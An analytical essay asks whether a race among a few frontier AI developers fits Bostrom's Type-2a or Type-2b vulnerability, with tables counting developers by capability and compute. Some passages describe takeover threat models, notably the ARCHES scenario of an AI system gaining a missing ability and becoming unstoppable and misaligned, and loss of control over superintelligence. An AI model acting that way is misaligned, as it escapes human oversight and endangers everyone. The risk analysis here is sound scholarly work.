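# Is a race among a few frontier AI labs a Type-2b vulnerability?

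## Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis and its four types

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the idea that technological progress will sooner or later produce something that devastates civilization by default, unless the world first becomes much better at policing and governing itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea in detail in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) and sorted the ways it could come true into four types: Type-0, Type-1, Type-2a and Type-2b. He defined Type-2b, which resembles pollution, for cases in which "a great many actors" each do a little damage. The companies that train the most capable AI models may also be adding to a shared danger, but there are only a handful of them. Does a race among these companies count as a Type-2b vulnerability, or does it belong under another heading?

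The answer could matter for which remedies work. For example, penalties after the fact can work against many small polluters even if a few cheats escape them, but may fail where a single cheat can do all the damage. The answer also affects whether one careful company achieves anything, since Bostrom thought that one actor's extra caution might not help much against Type-2a and would do basically nothing against Type-2b.

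### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is an idea, discovery or invention. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and the rest have been shades of grey (moderately harmful, or mixed blessings). A black ball would be a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

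Bostrom uses "technology" in a very wide sense that includes scientific ideas, institutional designs and ideologies as well as machines. He also admits that the urn is a crude metaphor and suggests some refinements. Strings might connect some of the balls, so that pulling one out drags others after it. A throng of prospectors, all reaching in for gold and glory, might replace the single hand. The version with prospectors is the closest to a race, because it includes people's reasons for reaching in as well as what the urn contains.

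Loosely, the hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, a set of capabilities will at some point arrive that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Bostrom defines both this condition and "devastation" specifically.

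### The default condition and the threshold

The semi-anarchic default condition is the present state of the world, and it has three features.

One is a limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or a small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Every state tries to prevent murder, but murders still happen.

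Another is a limited capacity for global governance. States have no reliable way to solve coordination problems with one another, especially when vital security interests are at stake. Bostrom's usual example is nuclear disarmament. All sides in the Cold War accepted that the danger was real, but humanity still spent well over ten trillion dollars building and maintaining nuclear arsenals.

The remaining feature is diversity of motives. The world contains a great many people and states, and many of them are substantially motivated by money, power, status or comfort. A very few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at great harm to themselves.

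The condition is a matter of degree, and the world could leave it, so the hypothesis does not predict doom. Bostrom describes the world as stabilized against a vulnerability when changes in policing or governance keep that vulnerability from leading to catastrophe.

Bostrom defines civilizational devastation as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts for over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is roughly 1.2 billion people, and as a share of humanity it is more than double the combined toll of the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War. The Great Depression came nowhere near the economic threshold: by the estimate Bostrom gives, it cut the world's output by no more than 15 per cent, and economies had regained most of that loss a few years later. Bostrom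 also describes a version of the hypothesis that sets the threshold at human extinction. He chose the lower threshold because he wanted to know when the consequences of staying in the default condition would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it, and a catastrophe short of extinction would be enough.

Bostrom's threshold is still extremely high by the standards of AI legislation. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies). An accident that killed a thousand people would exceed California's death threshold twenty times over but fall short of Bostrom's by a factor of about a million. Evidence that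 an AI company could cause a catastrophe in the legal sense is therefore not yet evidence of a civilizational vulnerability.

### The four types

A Type-0 vulnerability is a technology with a hidden risk, whose discovery leads by default to civilization accidentally devastating itself. Bostrom takes the idea from the history of nuclear testing. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a self-sustaining reaction in the surrounding air or water. Further calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test, in 1945, confirmed this. But in 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo test to yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, and it yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. If the earlier calculation had contained the mistake instead, and the air had been able to burn, the 1945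 test would have ended human history.

Bostrom's cleaner illustration of Type-0 is "surprising strangelets," in which a high-energy physics experiment starts a process that converts ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists' analyses give this a negligible chance, though an analysis can have a hidden flaw. Bostrom counts a disaster as Type-0 only if it comes from bad luck rather than a failure to coordinate. The key actors must have wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the harms, so that they would have gone ahead even if they had been adequately coordinated. A developer that sees a danger and continues only because a rival will is outside Type-0.

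A Type-1 vulnerability is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. Bostrom's example is "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but Bostrom imagines that a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, since other scientists would have discovered it independently. Among billions of people, some hundreds would each want to destroy a city, for reasons ranging from ideological hatred to curiosity. Losing hundreds of cities would devastate civilization, even if no single person could do that much damage alone.

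The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to make and still count as a vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make a single bulky bomb, most cities would probably survive, and the scenario might not count. A pathogen that took the same team a year to make would count if one release could kill billions, because only one team would have to succeed.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors have the ability to cause civilization-devastating harm and, in the default condition, face incentives to use it. A technology can create this vulnerability by changing those incentives, even if it doesn't make destruction any easier. Bostrom's illustration is called "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each had nuclear forces that could survive an attack and hit back, with missile submarines as the most secure part, and many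 strategists think this kept the peace. Bostrom imagines instead a technology that makes submarines easy to track, weapons that a nearby blast destroys more easily, and missile launches that nobody can detect in time. The side that struck first would destroy the other and would survive, or believe it would survive, more or less unscathed.

In *How vulnerable is the world?*, a 2021 essay for general readers, Bostrom and van der Merwe point out that war could start even if neither government wants it, because one side might strike only out of fear that the other side's fear will lead it to strike. They also suppose that the weapons are easy to hide, which makes the case worse because the two governments could not design an inspection scheme that either would trust.

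In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors face incentives to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect is civilizational devastation. None of them needs to be powerful. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming", in which the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it actually is, so the world faces a rise of 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about 3. Fossil fuels are also more plentiful and cheaper to extract in this scenario, and clean energy is more expensive. Each driver and each electricity user would add an imperceptible amount to the problem, and none of them could cause or prevent the disaster alone.

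### Ordinary motives

Type-2a and Type-2b share a number because in both, the incentives would lead a wide range of what Bostrom and van der Merwe call "normally motivated actors" to take the damaging course. In a Type-1 scenario, by contrast, the person who sets off the bomb has very unusual values.

For Type-2a, Bostrom argues that a handful of actors able to launch a first strike would not be very alarming if only one in a million such actors would ever choose to. It becomes alarming when they have a reason that would lead almost anybody in their position to strike, such as the wish to pre-empt an attack.

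Bostrom illustrates Type-2b with a private action, open to nearly everyone, that saves each person who takes it a fraction X of annual income but devastates civilization if half the world's population takes it. At X = 0 hardly anyone would take it, but more people would as X rises. Bostrom guesses that half of humanity would take it at a small value of X, perhaps below 1 per cent, which he thinks is consistent with how little most people give to global charity. If greater altruism doubled this tipping point from 1 per cent to 2 per cent, it would prevent the devastation only in cases where the private gain lay between those two figures.

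Whether AI company leaders are reckless or well-meaning cannot settle whether the race falls under Type-2a or Type-2b, because both types allow for decent people under pressure.

### What a frontier developer is, and what it means to race

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, treat frontier AI as the "particularly capable" part of general-purpose AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also identifies frontier AI by capability, sets no fixed threshold for computing power, and notes that the boundary moves as the technology advances.

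Computing power is easier to measure than capability, and SB 53 uses it to define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a broad general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later rounds of fine-tuning. A fixed threshold becomes outdated as the frontier advances, and the law tells a state agency to review its definitions every year. Capability is the better guide for a question about racing because developers compete to have the most capable model rather than to use the most computing power.

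Developers race when they gain from being ahead and can get ahead by putting less time or effort into safety. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) divides the incentive into two parts: a lab that arrives sooner improves its chance of winning the commercial prize, and it bears only part of the extra danger its speed creates. If there are three identical labs and a catastrophe at any one would wipe out all three, a lab that speeds up considers the threat to its own stake but not to the other two, so it counts only a third of the hazard it adds. Gan's calculation leaves out losses to everyone outside the industry. The risks to other labs and to outsiders together form what economists would call a risk externality, a chance of harm that one actor's choice imposes on others who never agreed to it.

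In Gan's model, safety effort stays fixed and the labs choose only their speed. Other accounts focus on the precautions themselves. Bengio and colleagues define a "race to the bottom" as competition that drives actors to cut safety precautions, quality standards or oversight step by step to gain an advantage. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes two teams whose competitive incentives lead them to take risks that society would consider irresponsible. ARCHES labels its unsafe development races "Type 2a", but the label comes from a separate classification unrelated to Bostrom's.

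Some experimental evidence indicates that the pressure works on ordinary people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Appetite for risk alone did not explain the pattern. The experiment cannot show how strong the pressure is inside a company with a board, lawyers and a safety team, but it suggests that the pressure works on people without unusual motives, as both branches of Type-2 require.

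### Classifying the race without accepting the hypothesis

Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, but says that on the available evidence it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) approves of raising it as an open question, because a question can be worth asking before anyone knows the answer. Nielsen also proposes a rival, the Friendly World Hypothesis. Roughly, it holds that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make its own end near-inevitable, even if the default condition persists. He treats the two hypotheses as ends of a range, with many possible positions in between.

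A reader anywhere on that range can classify the race, because classifying it doesn't require expecting harm. The question is whether the harm, if it came, would come from one developer's act or from the combined acts of all of them. Anyone who claims that the race really is a vulnerability, and will very probably end in devastation if the default condition persists, is committed to the hypothesis, because one black ball is enough to make it true. Bostrom's types can be applied to the race on the weaker, conditional reading. His brief suggestion, in a note, that a race to superintelligence could be a case of Type-2a can be read the same way.

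## What separates Type-2a from Type-2b

Bostrom defines Type-2a by the harms that "powerful actors have the ability to produce", and Type-2b by the combined effect of a great many "slightly damaging" actions. These definitions differ in several ways. Nuclear strikes fit Type-2a on every difference and car exhausts fit Type-2b, but a handful of AI developers are harder to classify. They are few, like the superpowers, but each may differ from a superpower in what it can do alone, so each difference between the definitions needs its own test.

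### Four tests

The simplest test is the number of actors. For Type-2a, Bostrom expects the actors to be mostly states, perhaps with a few especially powerful non-state actors, and in some scenarios only two superpowers. Type-2b involves incentives that affect a substantial fraction of the world's population. He gives no numerical cutoff between the two types, so his paper doesn't settle how to classify a case with 200 actors.

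The sufficiency test is whether one actor's action could by itself cause civilizational devastation, with certainty or with a serious probability. Bostrom relies on this difference when he contrasts "safe first strike" with "worse global warming". In the nuclear scenario, some actor can take a single action that is destructive enough, whereas in the warming scenario "no such actor need exist". The word "need" still allows for such an actor, so a world could have both vulnerabilities.

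Incentives don't clearly separate the two types, since both involve ordinary motives and actors can respond to one another in both. Type-2a does not require mutual fear. Each superpower in "safe first strike" is afraid of the other, but Bostrom also imagines a government that launches a nuclear assault for economic gain, for example because new manufacturing technology has made physical resources more valuable. That government would have a reason to attack even if it feared nobody. Mutual pressure can also drive a Type-2b scenario. It accounts for almost everything that happens in Bostrom's "runaway mob", where the mob keeps growing because it kills anybody it meets who refuses to join. AI developers watch and react to one another, which makes their situation a race, but this alone does not place the race under either type.

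The remaining test is how the harms combine. Greenhouse gases do their damage by accumulating, whereas a single nuclear first strike is enough to cause devastation. Accumulation can also cause damage suddenly, as in one variant of "worse global warming" where gas builds up in the atmosphere for a long time without much visible harm before temperatures shoot up. Neither definition clearly covers harms that combine like two chemicals that are safe apart but explosive together.

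### Two conditions in Type-2b

Bostrom describes the actors in a Type-2b vulnerability as both numerous and "individually insignificant", but he never discusses cases where only one of these conditions holds.

Having many actors and having each do only slight damage usually go together. If harms simply add up, each of a million equal contributors causes a millionth of the total, while each of five causes a fifth. A fifth of the smallest death toll that counts as civilizational devastation would be 3 per cent of the world's people, or about 240 million deaths, which is not slight damage. So as long as the harms add up, a small group of actors cannot devastate civilization through contributions that are all insignificant.

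However, a large number of actors does not guarantee that each one does only slight damage. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, there are many bombers and none could devastate civilization alone, but each destroys a city. Bostrom classifies the scenario as Type-1 because the bombers have very unusual motives. If they had ordinary motives, such as money, the scenario's structure would be close to Type-2b, but it would still not meet the requirement that each actor's damage be slight.

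A developer that contributed a fifth of a shared danger would be insufficient to cause the devastation alone, but it would not be insignificant, because its choices would still matter a great deal. Showing that no single AI lab could devastate civilization would therefore not be enough to establish that the race is Type-2b.

Restricting attention to ordinary motives, as both branches of Type-2 do, and sorting cases by number and sufficiency gives four cells:

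| | One actor's action could be enough | Only the combination is enough |
|---|---|---|
| **Few actors** | Type-2a. Example: two superpowers, either of which could launch a devastating first strike | No clear label. Example: several governments that each kill a large part of their own population |
| **Many actors** | No clear label. Example: a profitable experiment that thousands of small laboratories could run, and that could start a pandemic killing billions | Type-2b. Example: billions of people burning fossil fuels in a very sensitive climate |

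In his conclusion, Bostrom mentions only two of these cells. He contrasts "a few powerful state actors" with a mass of weak ones, so number and strength vary together. This may have been enough for his purposes, since he wanted to show different ways civilization could be vulnerable and did not promise a complete grid. But if the relevant actors in the AI race are three to ten developers, the race belongs in the top row, while Type-2b is in the bottom row. Under the sufficiency test, the race would then fall into either Type-2a or a cell that Bostrom never named.

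### Few actors who can do it only together

The definition of Type-2a is ambiguous in a way that matters here. "Powerful actors have the ability" can mean that each actor has it, or that they have it together, as four people might have the ability to lift a piano. Bostrom's contrast with global warming supports the first reading, because he writes there of "some actor" and "some action".

In note 48, however, Bostrom uses the joint reading. He imagines political leaders who would kill an extremely large fraction of their own people if it helped them keep power or gain resources. Today this would usually backfire by sparking revolts and crashing the economy. A centralized AI police force that could suppress any resistance, and robots that could replace human workers, might remove those restraints. Bostrom calls this a special case of Type-2a, in which a set of regimes "jointly achieve the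 devastational threshold".

The word "jointly" matters here because the threshold is so high. Only India and China have more than 1.2 billion inhabitants, so any other government could kill its entire population without reaching the threshold in deaths. Most regimes in the example would fail the sufficiency test, but Bostrom still puts them under Type-2a, presumably because they are few and each does terrible harm.

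The note is good evidence that Bostrom would not automatically move a case to Type-2b once no single actor is sufficient, but it is weaker evidence about a race, because the regimes do not compete. Each has domestic reasons for killing that would remain even if the other regimes behaved well. Bostrom also doubts that the incentives would last, since a ruler with an AI police force could stay in power without mass killing, and automation would create enough wealth to support everyone. A few large developers who endanger the world only together would differ from his example in an important way if they also pushed one another to continue, and one could argue that they deserve their own category.

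*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, by Critch and Krueger, describes a case involving AI developers. Group A deploys a powerful system that manages the development of other machine learning systems. The system cannot yet transform the world unstoppably because it lacks one key cognitive ability. Around the same time, Group B releases an open-source algorithm. Group A's system learns about the algorithm, uses it to acquire the missing ability and becomes unstoppable. Nobody has made a coordinated effort to align the combined system with human survival, so it is relatively likely to be misaligned.

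Critch and Krueger compare this to countries that keep emitting carbon because each follows its local economic incentives, and they warn that the world could accumulate "AI pollution". The comparison fits the incentives better than the mechanism. Two tonnes of carbon dioxide do about twice the damage of one, but Groups A and B supply different ingredients, and either might be harmless without the other. The arithmetic about fifths and millionths therefore does not apply, and just two actors can cause a disaster through contributions that look minor.

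The case also shows that the sufficiency test must specify which of the other competitors' effects to exclude. The test is more useful if it excludes their dangerous contributions but keeps their competitive pressure. A developer that could still cause devastation is then sufficient, even if it would never have taken the risk without rivals. Group B is not sufficient, because without Group A's system its algorithm would have had nothing to complete. If the test instead counted Group A's running system as a given, Group B's release would be sufficient, but so would the last tonne of carbon before a climate threshold.

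ARCHES labels unsafe development races "Type 2a", which matches Bostrom's label only by coincidence. Its "Type 2b" is the economic displacement of humans by AI systems, and its numbers refer to steps in a causal chain. Tier 1 covers the ways someone might deploy an AI system that humanity could not survive, and Tier 2 covers social conditions that make such a deployment more likely. A race can lead to the joint disaster of Groups A and B, or lead a single team to misjudge its own system, so the ARCHES label is compatible with either column of the table and does not support Bostrom's placement of the race.

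### Many actors who could each do it

In a Type-1 vulnerability, the devastation comes from the apocalyptic residual, whose motives are very unusual. Bostrom has no label for a technology that many people could use to devastate civilization and many of them would use for ordinary reasons.

Suppose that 5,000 small laboratories could each earn a good profit from a biological procedure with a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a pandemic that kills billions. A laboratory director with normal motives might well accept those odds. If all 5,000 went ahead and the accidents were independent, the chance of at least one pandemic would be above 99 per cent. The number of laboratories makes disaster almost certain, but a single accident would cause the damage, so this isn't a Type-2b vulnerability.

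Outside the definition itself, Bostrom treats the small number of empowered actors as a feature of Type-2a. This counts against including the laboratories, even though they fit the wording of the definition if anyone who can devastate civilization is a powerful actor. He considers it very helpful in Type-2a cases if even a few powerful states become more peaceable, but a change of heart in a few of the 5,000 laboratories would achieve very little.

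Bostrom describes one mechanism that belongs in this cell, the "unilateralist's curse". If many actors can each take some step unilaterally, the chance that at least one of them takes it approaches certainty as their number grows. This holds even if they all share the same goals and none of them wants a catastrophe, because some will misjudge the evidence. Bostrom's example is a decision to publish the design of a nuclear weapon.

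The difference from Type-1 affects which remedies could work. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković suggests working against totalitarianism to shrink the apocalyptic residual, the people who want to destroy civilization, because he thinks totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of them. That could help with a Type-1 vulnerability, but it would do little about 5,000 directors who want to make a profit.

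A race among frontier AI developers is not a Type-2b vulnerability as long as there are only a few of them. It could become one if thousands of others became able to build equally dangerous systems.

### When the harm is a gamble

A nuclear first strike is meant to destroy, but Type-2a does not require that intent, so it can still apply to AI developers, who do not mean to destroy anything. Bostrom shows this by returning to "Castle Bravissimo", his imagined 1945 test that ignites the atmosphere.

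Bostrom supposes that careful calculations had given a 1 per cent probability that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere, and that scientists would have needed another ten years to establish whether the true probability was zero or one. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would presumably have wanted humanity to wait. But they would also have feared that Germany had an advanced bomb project and that Hitler would not stop for a 1 per cent risk. They might have decided to test the bomb so that Nazi Germany would not end up as the only nuclear power. The strategic situation gives the key actors a reason to proceed even though none of them wants the atmosphere to burn. Bostrom says that the scenario therefore fits Type-2a, except that the devastating harm is probabilistic and takes the form of a risk externality.

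Even a mistaken belief about the rival is enough to create the pressure. Bostrom adds, citing Hitler's armaments minister Albert Speer, that the physicist Werner Heisenberg seems to have discussed a runaway reaction with Hitler, which may have further dampened Hitler's enthusiasm for a bomb. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe a similar asymmetry today in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme to acquire artificial general intelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project, but Rendall et al. judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

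In note 29, Bostrom writes that a real-world version of this kind of Type-2a vulnerability could arise in a race to develop machine superintelligence. In unfavourable circumstances, a leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and giving up its lead to a developer willing to take greater risks. He cites a formal model of such a race by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

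In note 29, Bostrom writes only that the situation "could arise", and he confines it to superintelligence. He also assumes that the sufficiency test is met, since the danger comes from one developer launching one unsafe system. If that assumption is right, the race has the same structure as Castle Bravissimo, and Type-2a is the natural label. If an unsafe launch could do only limited damage, or could do great damage only in combination with other developers' systems, the note does not apply and classifying the race requires a separate argument.

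Rendall and colleagues show that one race can contain both the deliberate and the accidental form of Type-2a. Some analysts they discuss worry that AI could locate an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would nearly make "safe first strike" real. Others, such as the political scientist James Fearon, expect countermeasures to work even against superintelligence, but mistaken fears could still make a government quick to fire in a crisis. The accidental form is the loss of human control over superintelligent systems. Rendall and colleagues write mainly about states, so their argument applies to companies only if a company could also start a war or lose control of such a system.

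Risks can add up across developers without making the race a Type-2b vulnerability. If five labs each take an independent 1 per cent risk of devastation, the total risk is about 4.9 per cent, but any disaster would still be the work of one lab. The risks also don't always add up. In Castle Bravissimo, the uncertainty is about a fact of the atmosphere, so nobody would learn anything new from a second identical test. Similarly, if five labs all rely on the same safety method, and it has a 1 per cent chance of being worthless, the total risk may stay close to 1 per cent.

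All these figures are far below "extremely likely", the phrase Bostrom uses in the vulnerable world hypothesis. His definition of Type-1 includes the phrase, but his definition of Type-2a requires only an ability and an incentive. It would take about 300 independent gambles at 1 per cent each to raise the total risk to 95 per cent. A race could therefore fit the definition of Type-2a but involve too little risk per gamble, or too few gambles, to make the hypothesis true.

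### Rivalry or misjudgment

If an accident in an AI lab has nothing to do with racing, Type-0 is the better label. Bostrom's condition for Type-0 can serve as a test: would the labs still proceed if they had a binding agreement that all of them would keep? If so, the fault is usually misjudgment and not the race.

Suppose a leading lab puts the risk of devastation at 10 per cent if it launches now, 20 per cent if its less careful rival launches instead, and 1 per cent if everybody waits three years. Without an agreement to wait, the lab has a reason to launch, and even a selfless director might do so. It would wait if there were an agreement, so the race is the cause of the launch. Suppose instead that every lab puts the risk of launching at one in a million, and that all of them have overlooked the same flaw. They would launch with or without an agreement, causing a Type-0 disaster. Better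 knowledge could prevent that disaster, which is why another proposal by Ćirković, to map the space of possible technologies and find the dangerous ones in advance, is attractive. Better knowledge alone would not have helped the Manhattan Project's leaders in Bostrom's scenario, because they already knew about the 1 per cent risk.

The test is harder to apply when the actors know the danger and would gamble anyway. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a model of two states to distinguish several strategic situations. In "Trust", both states prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but each fears pausing while its rival races on to a risky victory. That is a coordination failure, not Type-0. In "Preemption", racing is the only stable outcome, even if both states accept that it will probably end in ruin. This could still be a coordination failure, because states that race out of distrust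 might gladly sign a binding agreement. But if each state prefers a chance of winning to a shared pause, and so would refuse even a binding agreement, coordination between the two would not stop the race. They would not be making Type-0's mistake either, since they understand the odds.

The classification depends largely on who has to be coordinated. Bostrom writes of the key actors, which suggests only the labs. But in a note on "surprising strangelets" he says there is a coordination problem if the people who fund physics experiments care less about safety than the public that pays for them. By that broader reading, an agreement among AI labs is not adequate coordination if it leaves out everyone else who would suffer. If Gan's three labs agreed to act as one, each would count the hazard to all three, but they would still ignore losses outside the industry. If they then took a gamble that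 the public would have refused, the problem would be a risk externality, and Type-2a would fit better than Type-0.

A race can also cause the misjudgment. According to ARCHES, an unsafe development race makes it more likely that a team will fail to recognize how powerful its system is or that it is misaligned. A lab that has cut its testing from two years to three months may sincerely believe its system is safe. If asked on launch day, its managers would say they would proceed under any agreement, so the disaster would look like Type-0. If an agreement had been in place from the start, they might have tested for the full two years and found the flaw. The imagined agreement should therefore cover the whole project, including the time for testing, not only the decision to launch.

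## Deciding who counts as an actor and how many there are

The number of actors in the race depends on what counts as an actor. Two governments dominate AI, a handful of companies train the leading models, and OpenAI alone serves around a billion users, who help pay for the next model. The race can look like a contest between two superpowers or like a crowd of people who each do something slightly harmful, so a careless choice of unit could determine how the race is classified.

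### States, companies and crowds

Rendall and colleagues treat states as the racers, above all the United States and China. This suits their interest in war, since companies don't command nuclear forces. It gives two actors with very unequal computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Each of the largest American cloud companies owned more than that. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that China has only three of the 60 largest AI data centres.

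The number of actors also depends on whether we count the companies that own the chips or the ones that train the best models, since these are mostly different companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic are not in that group because they rent nearly all of their computing power.

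The widest count includes investors, employees, customers and deployers (businesses that build AI models into their own products). Each customer adds a tiny amount to the revenue that pays for the next model. On this count, the race looks a lot like a Type-2b vulnerability.

Even climate change, the model for Type-2b, has few actors if the unit is the state. Billions of people drive, heat their homes or use electricity, but there are only about 200 states, and a handful of large economies, led by China and the United States, produce more than half of all emissions. Later in his paper, Bostrom treats states as actors too. He worries about states that free-ride on other states' emission cuts, and points out that a state with perfect control over its own polluters would still need enough other states to agree to the same rules.

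For nuclear weapons, the model for Type-2a, the count can change in the opposite direction, from few actors to many. Only nine states have them, but Bostrom notes that many people within a state may be able to launch them. He cites Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear planner, who claims that for much of the Cold War the United States delegated launch authority several levels down the chain of command. Even more officers were physically able to launch the weapons without having the authority. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three of the country's nuclear briefcases.

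If changing what counts as one actor were enough to reclassify the AI race, it would also reclassify both of Bostrom's own examples, and the distinction between the types would be useless. The classification therefore needs a rule for deciding what counts as one actor.

### Who can take the action or withhold it

A reasonable rule is to count those who can independently decide whether to take the harmful action. Applying it means naming the action, then asking who can take it without anyone else's permission and whose refusal would prevent that particular act.

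In the climate case, the harmful action is burning fuel. A driver can make a journey or stay at home, so drivers count. Governments are very important to the remedy because they can tax petrol, but they don't make the journey. A government that runs coal-fired power stations also counts as an emitter. In "safe first strike", the action is a national attack, so governments count. If the worry were an unauthorised launch instead, every officer who could fire a weapon alone would count. The same arsenal can therefore involve a few actors for one kind of harm and hundreds for another.

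For an AI race, the action in Bostrom's note 29 is launching a powerful system before it is safe, and the developer's leadership decides whether to do that. A customer who cancels a subscription removes roughly a billionth of OpenAI's users, too few to stop a launch. Investors and cloud companies have much more influence, since they can make a launch slower or more expensive, but they can't order one. An engineer usually can't launch a system alone, but might be able to copy and leak a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Everyone with enough access to do that counts as an actor for that harm.

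Deployers are the most difficult group. As long as a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can cut off a deployer that misuses it. Bostrom suggests a similar arrangement for DNA synthesis, which a few closely monitored companies could sell as a service so that people wouldn't need to own the machines. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, though, anybody with suitable hardware can run and modify the model, and the developer can no longer withhold it. One developer can therefore create thousands of new actors by publishing weights.

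The rule leaves some doubt because independence is a matter of degree. A chief executive may need the board's support, and a government may be able to forbid a launch. The company is still the natural unit to count as long as it can launch without asking the government first. If the state ran the project itself, the state would be the actor.

### How many developers there are in late 2026

The number of companies depends on how close to the frontier a developer has to be. Three cut-offs give quite different lists.

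| Cut-off | Companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of the best public models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | 3 |
| Within about a year of the best | The same three, plus Meta, SpaceX and Moonshot, and possibly Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai | 6 to 9 |
| Any organisation that trains large general models | All of the above, plus Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Mistral, Cohere, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, Naver, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and others | At least 20 |

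The best evidence for the top row comes from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester that combines nine evaluations into an Intelligence Index. Its page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives Anthropic's model 65, the highest score of 74 models. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, at about 62, and gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 60. The order depends on the test, and *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on its own set of 206 professional tasks.

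Even this short list is unstable. When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced the current version of the index on October 27, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places with scores of up to 58, and Google's best model scored 50. A strict observer would have counted two leading companies in October and three in November.

The middle row requires more judgment, since nobody can convert index points directly into months. Moonshot, a Chinese lab, scored 46 in October with Kimi K3.1 Pro, 12 points behind the leader. The top score then rose by 7 points in about three weeks, so a 12-point gap need not mean a long delay. Kimi also came first on one of the nine evaluations, a test of work in a computer terminal, and Meta's Muse Wonder Full came first on another. SpaceX, which acquired the AI lab xAI, is on the list mainly because it has enough computing power to catch up. DeepSeek and Z.ai are more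 doubtful candidates. Their best models scored 32 in October, below Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5, although DeepSeek's entry was from its lighter "Flash" line.

The last row has no natural end, because it depends on how large "large" is.

Computing power is another way to judge who is in the race. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each of five leading developers used at the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents. The last column below compares these estimates with a world total of 16 million working chips, the reference figure in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

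| Developer | Median estimate (millions of H100s) | 90 per cent range (millions) | Approximate share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | 7% |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceX | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | 4% |

Together the five used about 38 per cent of the world's working AI chips. The share would be 51 per cent if chips took longer to install and only 12 million were running, but Epoch AI thinks the true share was probably under half. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems, open-weight models and smaller developers' products.

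No single company dominates the five in computing power. Economists sometimes convert unequal shares into an equivalent number of equal-sized firms by dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares. For these five developers the result is about 4.5, close to the 5 that equal shares would give.

However, computing power is a poor guide to capability. Moonshot came within 12 points of the leader, even though Chinese companies own about a twentieth of the world's AI computing power.

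The right cut-off depends on how capable a system must be to cause devastation. If it must be more capable than any existing system, only the companies at the very front count. If last year's best models were already capable enough, every company in the middle row counts. Either way, the number is between three and nine, and the top row of the earlier grid applies.

### The developers that the law counts

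Legislators also have to decide which developers to cover, and they often do so by revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, puts its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026).

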